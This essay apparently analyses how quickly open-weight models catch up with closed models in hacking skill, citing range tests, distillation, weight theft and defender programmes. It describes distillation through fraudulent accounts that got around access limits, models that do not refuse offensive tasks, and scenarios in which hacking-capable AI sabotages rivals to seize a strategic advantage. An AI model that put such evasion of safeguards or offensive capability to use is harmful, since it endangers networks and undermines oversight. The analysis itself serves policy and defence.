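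These results can be consistent with a lag of only a few months, though they make Kimi K3 look further behind. Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, so by that measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Closed models could also rarely achieve arbitrary code execution before Mythos Preview. In July, a follower about five months behind was still at the level closed models had reached before the April jump, which made the difference in scores very large.

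The comparison was also preliminary. The testers could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and CAISI based its overall rating of the model on ExploitBench alone.

By October, a new estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, had built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This does not prove that GLM 5.3 would have beaten Kimi K3 on the same test, because Firefox is a different target from Chrome and a published fix may be a better clue than ExploitBench gives. Still, GLM 5.3 completed exploits for Firefox three months after Kimi K3, another open-weight model, had failed to complete any for Chrome.

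Open-weight models seem to trail by less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI found that they have lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, after an earlier estimate of three months. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks of various skills and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Estimate | Skill | How far open-weight models trail |
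|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | Various | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | Various | 8 to 10 months |

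The estimates show opposite trends. The institute found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025, while *How far behind are open models* found that the general lag had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Hacking may have developed differently from other skills. But each estimate depends on a handful of model releases, and one strong release can move it by a month or two, so neither trend is very certain.

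### The lag holds while the public level rises

The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, shows why a steady lead can be misleading. It compares Moonshot's next open-weight model with the restricted model that Anthropic had released in June. The institute had built harder ranges by then, including the new Doing Life, which simulates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Both models used the same tools and had no internet connection, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

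Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Even if Mythos 5's true success rate were 40 per cent and Kimi's only 20 per cent, Kimi would do at least as well in more than a fifth of ten-attempt comparisons. It is therefore fair, though imprecise, to call the results "comparable".

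Neither model could complete Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range. A week earlier, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models could. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, whose designers planted a route for the attacker. It has no planted route, so a model has to find weaknesses that nobody put there on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

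The fastest successful attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup mistake had given the model a head start. Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest that the leaders had improved a lot. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. On a separate test of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent, but neither solved any in the top category.

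Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. The institute concluded that the lag had broadly held at 4 to 7 months. In the same period, the skill that anyone could download had risen from the leaders' level of early 2026 to their level of June. If the lag holds, the leaders stay ahead, but each level of skill they reach becomes free to download some months later.

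The table shows how long closed models kept particular levels of skill to themselves.

| Level of skill | Closed model | Open-weight model that reached it | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's results on the 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| At least one success in ten on The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 |
| Mythos 5's results on Doing Life | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4, or 5 until the weights |
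| Completing Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, reported in December 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Unknown |

The relation is easy to write down. Let $C(t)$ be the skill of the best closed model in month $t$, and let $L$ be the relative lead in months. The best open-weight model then has the skill $C(t-L)$, and the difference between the two is

$$C(t) - C(t-L)$$

which is whatever the leaders gained in the last $L$ months. Suppose that the lead is five months and the leaders gain 4 points a month. The follower is 20 points behind. If the leaders speed up to 8 points a month and the follower keeps pace, the difference grows to 40 points, yet every level still becomes public five months after a closed model first reaches it. News that the leaders are pulling further ahead in points can therefore be true without giving anyone more time.

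Whether the relative lead or the fixed level matters more depends on the target. The fixed level matters more for a dentist's office whose network resembles Doing Life and has not changed since June. From November, an attacker could download a model capable of breaking into that network, and OpenAI having an even better model does not make the office any safer. A bank that checks its systems every month with the newest closed model benefits from the relative lead. It can find and fix weaknesses several months before an attacker with an open-weight model is able to find them, as long as the lead lasts and the bank makes the repairs in time.

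Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach the skill of the best closed models of December 2026 during 2027. If the lag is 4 to 7 months from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the first open-weight model that can complete Zero Energy would arrive between March and June. This is an extrapolation from a few releases, and Moonshot or its competitors could stall. But in July it was still uncertain whether open-weight models would follow the April jump at all, and by October one had. The NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

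### Why the true lag could be shorter or longer

The institute thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models. Testers can often get more out of a model by adapting the instructions and the software around it, but the institute made no special effort to do this for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with the weights can also train the model further on hacking. The institute gave every model the same number of tokens. If it had spent the same amount of money on each model instead, the cheaper open-weight models could have made more or longer attempts.

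Safeguards can reduce the practical lag even further. The testers switched them off in the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and so measured abilities that the public can hardly reach. That comparison is right for estimating what OpenAI or a thief with its weights could do. But a criminal with an ordinary subscription faces the safeguards, and may already find the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro more useful because it did not refuse any of the institute's tasks.

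Other errors make the lag look too short. Developers keep models to themselves for some time before release, but the lag is measured only from the release date. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI warns that these unreleased models may make the real lag longer than the measured one. If OpenAI had a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it five months after the release, OpenAI would have had a seven-month lead, while customers using the model for defence would have had only five months.

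Public benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The questions, and sometimes the answers, are on the internet, so developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. This may be why *How far behind are open models* found the lag to be nearly twice as long on private benchmarks. The paper measured general skills, so its figure of 8 to 10 months does not apply directly to hacking.

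ExploitBench has a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the public version but 39 per cent on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included discussions of the old ones. If the training data did include them, Kimi K3's 32 per cent on the public version probably overstated its skill too.

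The choice of test can affect the measured gap as much as these errors. In earlier tests, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, with two American models. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, Kimi scored 40.0 per cent, far below GPT-5's 73.5 but not much below Claude Opus 4's 46.9. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and trailed both by about 15 points.

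None of the ranges had a security team trying to stop the attack. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* adds that the new ranges also lacked cloud services and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. All the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company, but the effect on the lag is harder to predict. If the leading models are better at avoiding notice, followers are further behind in real attacks than on the ranges. An alert security team would also reduce the advantage of cheap models, because an attacker who needs 22 attempts to break in could be caught during any of the 21 that fail.

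## Which historical mechanisms act on AI models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on the British cyber ranges four months after Mythos 5 came out. Moonshot may have got there through its own research, by training on American models' answers, or with the help of published work. The route matters because a leader can block some routes by guarding its weights and turning away customers, but it cannot stop a rival from having the same idea.

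### Rivals working on their own

AI companies are much less isolated from each other than GCHQ was from the academics who ended its lead, and they reach similar levels of capability at similar times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The top ten, which came from several companies, lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress.

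One likely reason is that money can buy computing power, the main input to a strong model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed differences in test scores to computing power, progress shared by the whole field, methods private to one developer, and the peculiarities of each model. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Private methods mostly helped companies make small models cheaply. A rival that can pay for the same computing power should therefore come close to the leaders' performance without knowing their private methods. But the study mainly measured general knowledge and reasoning, and private methods mattered somewhat more on a mathematics test. They may also matter more for hacking, which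 a developer can train for specifically.

Rivals also learn from a public success what is worth trying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept the method and most of the reasoning hidden. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its own method. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach could work, as the Soviet Union knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could. According to the American government, DeepSeek also had more direct help.

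### Learning from a leader's answers

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, works best when the outputs include the working as well as the final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that solved under 1 per cent of the school mathematics problems it was given. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3 per cent. Training on worked solutions from three commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. On a harder set of problems, the model scored 11 per cent after training on final answers and only 12 to 16 per cent after training on worked solutions. A follower may therefore need a fairly capable model of its own before it can learn much from a leader's answers to hard problems.

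Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected answers from Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. They made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resellers spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

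A broader accusation came in September 2026, when a joint advisory by the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, the cyber security agency (2026), named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. According to the advisory, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 by distilling models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two models came out after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

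The advisory also reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out. That was enough time to collect Fable 5's answers but hardly enough to build a model around them, so Moonshot probably used them in a late stage of training.

Some specialists think Americans overrate distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Anthropic's figures give this some support. MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic detected and DeepSeek under 1 per cent, yet DeepSeek built one of the two leading open-weight models that the AI Security Institute tested in July. However, DeepSeek may have made other exchanges that Anthropic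 missed, or relied on other companies' models. Both sides also have interests to defend. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, while a memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai presents the American position as an effort to keep access to AI aligned with American interests.

Followers are also becoming less dependent on the leaders for such data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for the current practice of having a stronger model write training examples. That model need not be American. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* notes that the best open-weight models have become good teachers. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American developer Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. Followers could therefore still get good examples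 even if the leaders blocked every distiller.

Hacking partly tests how much distillation can pass on, because the leaders' safeguards withhold most of the answers a distiller would want. The Decoder suggested in July that this was why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but could not finish a single exploit. If so, safeguards meant to stop criminals had also protected the leaders' advantage. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 three months later, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations and the public American models had safeguards against such work. Moonshot probably taught its model the missing skills itself, perhaps on top of partly distilled general ability. The tests also differ, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weak at building exploits.

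### Theft, hiring and publication

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. An insider like Williams, who took exploit components from a defence contractor over about three years, might carry such a disk out of the building. Copying over a network is easier to obstruct. If a company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy.

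The best-known leaks involved less valuable models. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online while Meta was sending them to approved researchers. In 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral leaked through an employee of one of its customers. Companies may not notice a theft and have little reason to publicise one, so the public record is a poor guide to how often models are stolen.

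Stolen weights also lose value quickly while the field is moving fast. Someone who had stolen Mythos 5 in June would have been about five months ahead of anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The thief would have had a strong model, but not the methods or people needed to build its successor.

Researchers who change jobs take much of their knowledge of how to train models with them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023) thought this had become the main way better training methods spread, because the leading companies had stopped publishing them. For example, OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

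The companies are also hiring fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate that their headcounts almost double each year and another that they grow by 140 per cent. In a company that doubles in a year, at least half the staff are new, and some of them will have come from competitors. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

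Hiring probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, adjusted for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may be one reason OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than any Chinese developer, although OpenAI also has far more chips.

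Followers still benefit greatly from older publications. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to break down the gains in training efficiency into individual innovations. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, most of the gains came from two ideas: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers at Google published the first in 2017, and researchers at its subsidiary DeepMind published the second in 2022, so every follower has both.

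### Weights that developers give away

PGP, the encryption program that Zimmermann gave away in 1991, is a closer precedent for open-weight models than nuclear weapons, which no country has ever offered to all who wanted them. Users can adapt open-weight models much as they could adapt PGP. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models. Of these, 189 were official releases, and other people had adapted the remaining 1,792 from existing models. Such changes can add skills or remove a model's refusals.

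Chinese developers now supply many of the open-weight models that people use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single family of models. Interconnects reported in July 2026 that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had committed to open source as a strategy.

A developer that trails the leader has good reason to release its weights, because free models attract users who would otherwise pay the leader. That reason weakens if the developer takes the lead or if its government starts to worry about who else is using the model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, rivals could still match American models as quickly as before, but everyone else would wait longer for comparable models.

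### Why each level of skill gets cheaper

Some followers would arrive eventually even without leaks or gifts, because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two causes. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better methods need fewer calculations. If a developer spends an amount $i$, the function $f_h$ gives the number of calculations it can buy and $f_a$ gives the performance $p$ that these produce:

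$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). In one early example, the cost of training a program to label images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, so the leaders can reach higher performance than before (the performance effect).

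Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computation language models need differ enormously. A 2024 estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is near the low end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate near the high end, partly because it tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least computation.

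| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate, models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months |

Epoch AI's own 80 per cent range is 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimates rely on few models, and developers often do not reveal how much computing power they used.

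The following example combines the 6-fold figure with one from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which reports that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold each year. At those rates, the cost of reaching a given level of skill falls about ninefold a year, halving every 3.8 months. Suppose that a leader that spends $800 million per new model has just reached a certain level of hacking skill, and a follower spends $50 million per model.

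| Months later | Cost of that level | What the follower's $50 million would have cost at the start | What the leader's $800 million would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | $50 million | $800 million |
| 3.8 | $400 million | $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| 7.6 | $200 million | $200 million | $3.2 billion |
| 11.4 | $100 million | $400 million | $6.4 billion |
| 15.2 | $50 million | $800 million | $12.8 billion |

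The access effect lets the follower reach the leader's starting level after about 15 months. But the leader has also advanced in that time because of the performance effect, so it is still 15 months ahead. Given Epoch AI's range for the improvement in methods, the follower's wait could be between 8 and 30 months.

Real budgets also grow. The computing power used to train the leading models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. If both developers keep up that pace while methods improve sixfold, their effective computing power grows thirtyfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power then trails by

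$$12 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 30} \approx 8$$

months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* put the American advantage over China in AI computing at about ten to one, and the measured lag in hacking is 4 to 7 months. A national total is not one company's training budget, so the comparison is crude. It also assumes that the follower gets every improvement in methods at once. Even so, it suggests that Chinese developers could stay fairly close without distilling much.

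A leader's advantage shrinks at what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point beyond which better performance is no longer useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and few users would notice a further gain. Hacking a small company's badly defended network has a similar ceiling, because once a model breaks in every time, an attacker gains little from a better one. Better models may remain useful for much longer against well-defended targets.

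### What still holds followers back

The largest barrier is computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A follower with that much money would still have to wait, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

Better methods may also help large developers most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger, though all the runs were tiny by commercial standards. If other improvements work like this, a developer with a small budget benefits less from falling costs than the example assumes.

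The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Anthropic argues that this limits distillation as well as ordinary training, since both need chips. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, the controls failed to keep these chips from one of the most important followers. They could still have been useful, because without them Moonshot might have bought as many chips as it wanted and caught up sooner.

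A follower also needs a practised team. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company could train two models that differed more than fortyfold in how much performance they got from the same computing power. Some of that difference may reflect the models' different purposes, but it also suggests that even experienced teams get very uneven results. AI researchers can at least practise cheaply on small models, whereas bomb designers could not run frequent small nuclear tests.

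Finally, using a model costs money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that running a leading model through a benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, although the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. This cost hardly protects a small company's network, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on such a network cost about $42 each. Cost matters more for large searches. If checking one program thoroughly costs $1,000, checking 100,000 programs costs $100 million, which a state or a leading AI company can afford and most criminals cannot.

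### Whether computing power works like fissile material

Many proposals for controlling AI treat chips much as earlier governments treated uranium. Both are physical, expensive and available from only a few suppliers. A developer without enough chips cannot train the strongest models, even if it has stolen all the methods.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two weaknesses that supporters of controls on computing power admit. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and the release of trained weights has no nuclear equivalent. Every bomb needs its own core of plutonium or enriched uranium, so a country has to produce more material to build a second one. A model needs to be trained only once and each further copy costs almost nothing, so a single theft of the weights could supply every country that wanted them.

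The computing power a developer needs for a given model also shrinks over time, whereas a bomb of a given design always takes the same amount of plutonium. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 460 in three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if this continued until a single consumer chip was enough.

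Chips still matter somewhat after training because they limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. Computing power most resembles fissile material for a developer that wants to be first, and does so only slightly for a criminal who waits for an open-weight model.

### The case for a lead that grows

Followers have kept up so far, but some people at the leading companies and elsewhere expect this to end. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that progress depends mainly on how good a developer's models are. The developer with the best models would then improve fastest, and its lead would keep growing. Anthropic predicted in a 2023 pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to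 catch up in subsequent cycles".

A leader can also close several of the channels described above. If it does not release its best model, rivals cannot distil its answers and may not know what is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A leader with more chips can run more copies of its model to do research, and income from its products pays for more chips.

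A temporary lead might be enough to stop rivals from catching up. According to the doctrine, a developer or state that was far enough ahead could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to disable its rivals' defences at little risk to itself and then stop their AI programmes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI research accelerates sharply. Models that can hack make this more plausible, because they could sabotage a rival's data centres or steal its work.

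Whether AI research would keep accelerating depends partly on the returns to research, $r$. Doubling the total research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by $2^r$. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort. If $r$ is 1.2, a doubling of effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The next rounds multiply its efficiency by 2.7 and then 3.3, and progress keeps accelerating. If $r$ is 0.7, the gains shrink from 1.6-fold to 1.4-fold and then 1.3-fold, and the process fades. Published estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1, the threshold between these two outcomes.

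### Why followers might keep up anyway

Epoch AI thinks that many estimates of $r$ are misleading because they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. AI researchers could have ideas very quickly but still have to wait for the chips and data centres needed to benefit from them. Epoch AI therefore considers a runaway acceleration less likely than not, but still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in a single year. Better training data may need less extra computing power, so the bottleneck could be weak.

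Even if AI research sped up sharply, the lead in time might not grow. Suppose developers do research three times as fast once their models pass a certain threshold, and the follower is six months behind. When the follower reaches the threshold, the leader has already made 18 months' worth of ordinary progress beyond it. But the follower then speeds up too, and reaches that point six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to hold the follower back, for example by buying up chips or attacking its data centres.

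Rivals would anticipate a leader's attempt to dominate AI. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981 suggests that some governments would carry out such threats. A leader that kept its models secret to avoid sabotage would lose the sales that help pay for its chips.

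Armed forces may also be slow to use the technology they acquire. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, for *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI. He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with a wired jaw. Horowitz made a similar argument about aircraft carriers. *AI and International Security* leaves open whether computing power will become a decisive resource for states.

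The record so far favours the followers. Ho and colleagues found that the speed of AI progress roughly doubled around April 2024, shortly before reasoning models such as o1 appeared. Other developers soon built reasoning models too, so this acceleration did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. Anthropic's 2023 prediction has also not come true in hacking, since an open-weight model matched the company's June 2026 model within months. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can fairly reply that AI does not yet do most AI research by itself, so the evidence from 2026 cannot settle the question.

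### What scholars make of the comparisons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it is mostly software, and that private companies lead its development. They add that AI changes faster than nuclear technology did and that governments disagree about its dangers.

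Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Ord, for example, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that an AI developer should not put off safety work in the hope of a long secret lead. That lesson requires only that rivals can steal the ideas behind both bombs and AI models, even if the two are otherwise not much alike.

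The review's method partly explains its favourable conclusion. Hatz included only works that both studied a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so most of their authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. Some are still cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of the bomb, warn that this history is a single case and that its records may be biased.

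A wider set of cases helps with that problem. Michael Vermeer's 2024 RAND Corporation comparison covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Hatz cites it for the larger role of private industry in AI and its caution about overstating conclusions.

Scarce material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, encryption software crossed borders despite export rules, and the internet grew with little central control. In genetic engineering, scientists themselves paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. An AI model can resemble more than one of these four technologies during its life. The nuclear comparison is useful while the model needs thousands of scarce chips for training, but encryption is the better comparison once its weights are public.

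## What defenders did with the head start

While attackers lack models as good as the leading ones, software developers can use those models to find and repair flaws, and the repairs remain after attackers catch up. If Mozilla removes a flaw from its Firefox browser in May, an attacker who downloads an equally good model in October will not find that flaw in an updated copy. IBM used its secret knowledge of an attack to strengthen the DES cipher, which held up when outsiders discovered the attack years later.

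A repair protects only the users who install it in time. Suppose that defenders have a lead of $L$ months, that a maintainer publishes a patch in month $p$, and that half of the remaining users install it every $h$ months. When the lead ends, the share of users who have the patch is

$$1 - 2^{-(L-p)/h}$$

If defenders have a six-month lead and half of the remaining users update each month, a patch released after three months reaches 87.5 per cent of users before the lead ends. A patch released after five months reaches half of them, and one released after seven months reaches none in time. A better model shortens the search for the flaw, but that helps little if most of the delay comes from people writing and installing the patch.

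### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". It is the time between a capability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A clear forecast of a dangerous capability can start the buffer even earlier, and delaying its general release can make the buffer end later.

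Beyond searching for bugs, Toner suggests using the buffer to teach the operators of power grids and water systems about the attacks to expect, encourage new defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as illustrations and says that she is not a security expert. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

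The idea builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which separated measures that change which AI exists and who can use it from measures that reduce the harm once people have it. The paper compared this to climate policy, which both cuts emissions and prepares for the warming that happens anyway. It called the second kind of measure adaptation and divided it into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a water company worried about hackers, avoidance could mean police cooperation that makes attackers more likely to face trial. Defence could mean patching the computers that control the pumps, and remedy could mean keeping staff who can run the pumps by hand, which is useful even against a flaw that nobody has found yet.

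Bernardi and colleagues expected restrictions on AI to become less practical as training costs fell. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing power in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used by 2024. To keep that level of capability from spreading, a government would have had to supervise all of them, and more each year.

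### Who got access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use this kind of head start through Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing restricted models with defenders. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the announcement in April 2026. Anthropic chose them because many others depend on their software, so one repair could protect a great many people.

Anthropic reported in May that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

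On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners made up about 0.1 per cent of that number at most.

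Access widened again on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised a separate scheme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the same skill helps one person fix a flaw and another exploit it, so the models on general sale block most security work. Vetted customers can apply for one of three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins.
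- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems to test them.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations that are authorised to test safety systems.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of these levels on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, which measures complete attacks. For customers outside the scheme, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level, Anthropic relies on its vetting to prevent misuse. Such vetting might well have approved Peter Williams, who ran a defence contractor's hacking division while selling its exploits to a Russian broker.

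Two days later Anthropic started a programme for infrastructure operators. It also started OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly checks open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Announcing them, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### 217 fixes or 129,000 flaws

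By November, published counts of Glasswing's results differed widely, but they could all be right because they measured different things. The security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had said in October that its partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scanning of open-source software had produced another 5,500.

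| What was counted | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything Claude models flagged in open-source software, mostly unchecked |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 that no outside firm had checked |
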